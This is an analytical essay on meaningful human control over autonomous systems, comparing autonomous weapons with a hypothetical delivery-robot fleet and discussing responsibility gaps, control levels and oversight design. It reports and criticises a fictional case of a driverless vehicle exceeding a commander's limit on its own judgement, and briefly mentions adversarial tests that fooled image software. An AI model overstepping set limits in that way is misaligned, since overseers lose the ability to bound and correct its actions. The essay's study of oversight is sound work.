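How far design bounds a robot depends on what the developers have verified. They can prove when the software will start a crossing but, as the problem of low sun shows, they cannot prove a bound on the collision rate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly doubt that probabilistic guarantees on moral limits would hold in real applications. The premise is therefore true of some of the robot's behaviour, but people can easily overestimate how much they have bounded.

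It is also uncertain how often people make these decisions knowingly. A developer who halves the penalty for a collision may regard the change as purely technical. Rules that require someone to understand the system do not ensure that they do. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law where it would be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite him, doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because official procedures tell them to.

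Machine learning makes the required understanding harder to define. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* holds that tracing fails if people cannot understand how the behaviour unfolds. On a strict reading, nobody could trace the actions of a robot whose neural network they cannot explain. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is more lenient and draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain how. For example, someone can justifiably believe a reliable thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works. On this view, people can have good grounds to trust a thoroughly tested system even if they do not know how it reached a particular decision.

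Devitt's standard is closer to the original tracing condition, which requires an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects. A developer understands enough to be responsible for using a detector if they know that it misses 1 per cent of vehicles and that this figure does not hold in low sun, but knowing the figure alone is not enough. Devitt also makes the standard stricter as the stakes rise. A system may act on probabilities in low-risk tasks such as navigation, but it needs something closer to knowledge, along with appropriate human input, before it attacks a target.

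The third premise is the weakest. A farmer who fences in a bull decides where it can go but does not control what it does in the field. In Devitt's example, an expert archer who waits for a lull in the wind has meaningful control over the shot, while a novice who fires rashly does not. If the arrow had stabilisers that kept it on a programmed course, Devitt would say that no human controlled it, though it acted in line with human intent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control can be distant in time and space, so they could call this control if the archer understood the arrow and the arrow responded to the right reasons.

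Whether control by design is meaningful human control is partly a dispute about words, but it also matters in practice. An ordinary arrow keeps flying even if a child walks into the target area after the shot. Limits set on a machine in advance amount to control only if they reflect the relevant reasons and the machine, or a person still in contact with it, can respond when circumstances change.

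### Situations nobody foresaw

Designers cannot write rules for situations they have never imagined. Miller (2025), a philosopher, adds that software cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence. It can only follow rules based on physical features that stand in for them, such as a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying figures in light blue uniforms who have nobody close by. The delivery robot's rule against getting in the way of a rescue relies on flashing lights within 50 metres, so it would not cover a neighbour giving first aid to a man who has collapsed at the kerb.

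Such mistakes can be very unlike human ones. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini mention tests in which researchers made image software classify school buses as ostriches. They conclude that people should remain available to prevent errors that engineered safeguards miss.

A defender of control by design can reply that designers do not have to foresee every situation. They can program the robot to wait and call an operator whenever its surroundings are unfamiliar. They can also change the robot's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might remain under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane where it never met them.

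This is a good reply when stopping is safe and the robot can detect that something is unusual. To the robot, the neighbour giving first aid and the person being helped might look like any two people on a pavement, in which case it would not call anyone. A stop button on the robot's body would help, because the neighbour could press it. The reply is much weaker for some weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the Israeli Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. In that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school, and the weapon's limited sensors may not detect the change.

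### Controlling a rate and controlling a case

The company can choose how many collisions its fleet will have on average, but nobody can predict which crossings will go wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly argue that even if autonomous weapons made fewer errors than soldiers overall, they might still, in particular situations, make disastrous mistakes that a person would have avoided.

According to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. The order could be the company's rule that robots must look twice before crossing. The results below assume that all crossings are on quiet streets in ordinary light.

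| Outcome | If robots look twice | If robots look once |
|---|---|---|
| At most two collisions in a year | Happens in 99.9 per cent of years | Practically never happens |
| No collision on the next crossing | Fails once in 9 million crossings | Fails once in 94,000 crossings |

In Himmelreich's sense, the company has nearly full control over whether the fleet stays within two collisions a year, but almost none over whether the next crossing is safe, because that crossing would very probably be safe without the rule.

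If a robot looked once in ordinary light and hit a car it had failed to detect, a second look would have detected the car 99 times out of 100. Whoever decided on a single look can therefore be held responsible for that collision, although they could not have predicted it. People judge speeding drivers in much the same way, since speeding makes a crash more likely but not certain. In low sun, a second look would have made no difference, so the person to question is whoever let the robots cross in glare.

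Control over a rate can therefore be enough for accidents but not for deliberate attacks, because the law requires a judgement about each attack and a good average does not excuse an unlawful attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that commanders have Himmelreich's kind of control only if they can be confident that the battlefield resembles the one they planned for. They can be less confident of this when the battlefield is cluttered and changes fast.

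### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a responsibility gap, because their makers cannot fully predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how such a gap could arise in a war crimes trial. The commander says the software made a bizarre error nobody could have expected. The engineers say they had limited roles and could not test the weapon on every possible battlefield. A conviction requires intent or knowledge, so the court may be unable to convict anyone. They argue that compensation from the state would not fill the gap, because it would not punish individuals or declare the act a crime.

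The number of people involved in an attack makes it harder to single out one responsible person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out the strike.

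Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reply that people always make a chain of decisions before they deploy a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Those decisions do form a causal chain, but the tracing condition also requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both parts of the condition.

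The delivery company could easily end up in this position. Its developers know the detector fails in low sun and assume the manager will keep the robots away from such conditions. The manager accepts responsibility for the streets but believes the detector works in any light. A closer look at such a case will often reveal an ordinary failure, such as developers not passing on a warning they should have.

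Miller offers two answers to the wider problem. People are responsible for the bad results if they deploy a system when they know, or should know, that its behaviour is unpredictable. Designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility. This is a strong reply to Matthias because, as in the case of the coin, someone who chooses to rely on an unpredictable process cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse.

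Miller also argues that responsibility can be joint. Suppose a soldier reports a man laying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone images, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing. Organisations can close gaps in responsibility by assigning such responsibilities in advance. The delivery company could require the developers to report every known weakness and the manager to confirm in writing what will be done about it. It could also make them jointly responsible for crossings in low sun. Assigning responsibility after a collision cannot create a duty that someone did not have before it.

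*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* frames the problem as a "control gap". On this view, the main task is to build systems whose risk is morally acceptable, not to find someone to blame. This priority is sensible for designers, but people injured by these systems will still want a person to explain what happened.

### Prior and real-time control

The most direct challenge to control by design comes from Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the Red Cross. She writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute for this control in use". The laws of war require judgements about a particular attack, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The further a decision is from the attack in time and space, the harder it is to predict the consequences, and machine learning makes this harder still. Defina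 still sees an important role for designers, who may have to make weapons operate slowly enough for users to intervene.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, also treat design as only part of meaningful human control. They list three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that its use is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control.

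Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions in advance as far as possible, which they call prior control, and using real-time control for last-minute changes. People deciding before a moral problem arises have time to think but know less about the situation. Once the problem arises, they have better information but may have too little time.

Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make all the moral decisions but allow machines to carry them out. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. A naval mine programmed to explode when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship is a less clear case, as is an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. A delivery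 robot that waits in glare carries out a human decision, but it would be making a moral decision itself if it weighed a patient's need against the danger of rolling into the road.

Defina's argument is convincing for attacks whose lawfulness depends on facts that can change after launch. It does not apply well to the delivery robots, because their operators can do little once a robot has started crossing a street. Before the robot crosses, the company can combine preset rules with an operator's decision about that street at that moment.

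### Matching control to the task

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons and instead propose rules of the form "if the weapon does this task, in this place, by these means, then people must have this level of control". They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last column applies these levels to the delivery fleet.

| Level | Autonomous weapon | Delivery fleet |
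|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A worker steers the robot across |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Software suggests gaps in traffic and a worker chooses |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | The robot asks before crossing in glare |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | The robot crosses by itself, and an operator can hold it at the kerb |
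| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The robot crosses with no operator on duty |

Level 1 or 2 would be the default for weapons, and states would have to agree on every exception. They might accept level 4 for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, and level 3 for targets that people chose during planning, if someone confirms that nothing relevant has changed. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5, even with limits on area and time, unless those limits are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets.

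Several missiles fired at a particular line of tanks would meet that standard, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. A British Brimstone missile that searches a designated area for targets is a borderline case, and Amoroso and Tamburrini advise against making an exception for it. The original version of the missile was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select targets by laser.

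Such a strict default makes sense when an error can kill many people, but it would defeat the purpose of the delivery robots. If a worker needed two minutes to take over, steer and release a robot, 5,000 crossings a day would take 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The idea of varying control with the task is still useful. The company could allow level 4 on quiet streets in ordinary light, require level 3 in glare, and have a worker steer the robot past an accident.

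*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people working with robot swarms in emergencies, spreads control across design, training, deployment and review. It proposes that people and institutions control a system's purpose, its operating boundaries and its morally significant classifications, but it requires intervention only "where feasible". In the delivery fleet, one such classification might be whether the software treats a child on a scooter as a pedestrian or a vehicle.

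### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want armed forces to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that control implies direct supervision, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. Many Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a commander explains the aim and the limits and lets subordinates decide how to proceed. Hepworth and colleagues would treat autonomous machines in a similar way.

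They illustrate this with a fictional story. A commander orders a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour. The message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without an answer, and the commander later approves the decision.

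The story ends well because its writers chose the ending, so the outcome does not support the proposal. If a machine may exceed a limit whenever it calculates that the commander's aim requires this, the limit no longer bounds its behaviour, and the first premise of the case for control by design fails. A delivery robot that lost contact in low sun and crossed anyway to deliver a meal would be dangerous. The company could avoid this by letting the robot relax some limits, such as arrival time, but not others, such as the rule about glare.

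The proposal is closer to meaningful human control than its name suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require direct supervision, and the reasons a system could track include a commander's aims and limits. Hepworth and colleagues credit an earlier version of the term to Devitt, who proposed instructions modelled on the advance directives patients write for their medical care. These instructions would specify well-bounded actions for a range of situations, which is close to control by design. Hepworth and colleagues place accountability at the level of the military unit. That may help an army organise its work, but it does not resolve Amoroso and Tamburrini's concern that criminal courts need a responsible individual.

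### A landmine, a lift and an abandoned robot

Three machines that act without a person approving each action help to test these positions: a landmine ten years after a war, a lift in an office building, and a delivery robot that still works although its makers have disbanded and nobody supervises it.

| | Landmine | Lift | Abandoned robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does design bound its behaviour? | Yes, it explodes under enough weight | Yes, it moves only with its doors closed | Yes, as before |
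| Does it track relevant reasons? | No, the reason for laying it has gone | Yes, within its shaft | Only while the town stays the same |
| Does a person now understand it and accept responsibility? | Perhaps nobody | The owner and the maintenance engineer | No |
| Can anyone change or stop it? | Only by finding and clearing it | Yes | Only by seizing it |

Amoroso and Tamburrini note that landmines arguably fit the United States definition of an autonomous weapon. Design bounds the mine's behaviour precisely, and the soldier who laid it knew what it would do. If bounding behaviour were enough for control, the mine would still be under control when a farmer stepped on it years later. This is a good reason to require that a system keep responding to people's reasons. Defina would object to the mine from the first day because nobody controls it at the point of use. So would Miller, who would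 prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation.

The lift is a reason not to require human supervision in every case. Nobody watches each trip, but few people would call a well-maintained lift uncontrolled. It responds to the passengers' choice of floor and to the designers' reasons for keeping it still while the doors are open, and its owner can switch it off. But it runs in a closed shaft, where little can happen that the designers did not expect. The delivery company cannot claim the same degree of control by design over its robots on a public street.

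The abandoned robot shows that a robot can be reliable without being under human control. With 50 crossings a day and one collision per million crossings, it would have a collision about once in 55 years. If acceptable risk were all that mattered, it would count as being under meaningful human control. But if a new school opened on its route, nobody would update its map. Its makers may be to blame for leaving it running, just as the drunk driver is to blame for drinking, but they no longer control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes, and nobody fills that role for this robot.

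### Questions for the delivery fleet

An assessor could ask the company the following questions. The answers assume that the company has fitted the light sensors and that one crossing in ten would take place in glare.

The robots track the reasons of several groups. The reliability target reflects the interests of residents and the regulator, and the penalty for delay reflects those of the company and its customers. The company should be able to show that it consulted the people at risk. It should also check that the system responds to more distant reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system can respond perfectly to immediate reasons while failing to respond to distant ones. For example, each robot could follow every route command correctly while the manager's timetable filled a narrow pavement with robots.

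In ordinary light, the robots mostly respond to the facts that matter. But 500 crossings a day would take place in low sun, and the light sensor misses the glare in 5 per cent of them. In those 25 crossings, the robot relies on a second look that adds nothing. This should lead to about one crossing a year in front of an undetected vehicle, and one collision in ten years. The company can defend this risk as a reasonable threshold, but it must know the figure.

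*Who understands the limits and accepts responsibility for them?* The company should name one person who has read and signed the list of known weaknesses. If it can name only a developer who understands the detector and a manager who accepts responsibility for the streets, it has the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

Operators can do what the company expects of them while a robot is at the kerb, if the queue is short enough. They usually cannot once it is in the road, so their job description should state that they are not responsible for stopping every crossing that goes wrong.

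To test whether an investigator could find the decisions behind an incident, the assessor can choose ten past incidents at random and ask the company which software version was running, what limits were in force, who set them and why. If the company cannot provide this information for one of them, it may not be able to provide it after a serious injury either.

*Who can change the limits, and how fast?* The manager can close a street within minutes, for example if residents report that a school now finishes earlier. Retraining the detector takes months, so the company needs a rule for keeping robots out of situations where the detector is newly found to perform poorly until it has been retrained.

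If the company closes, the robots will finish any crossing they have started and then wait once the control room's signal stops. They would not carry on like the abandoned robot unless a forgotten computer kept sending the signal. The company should therefore set the signal to stop unless an operator confirms every 15 minutes that they are on duty.
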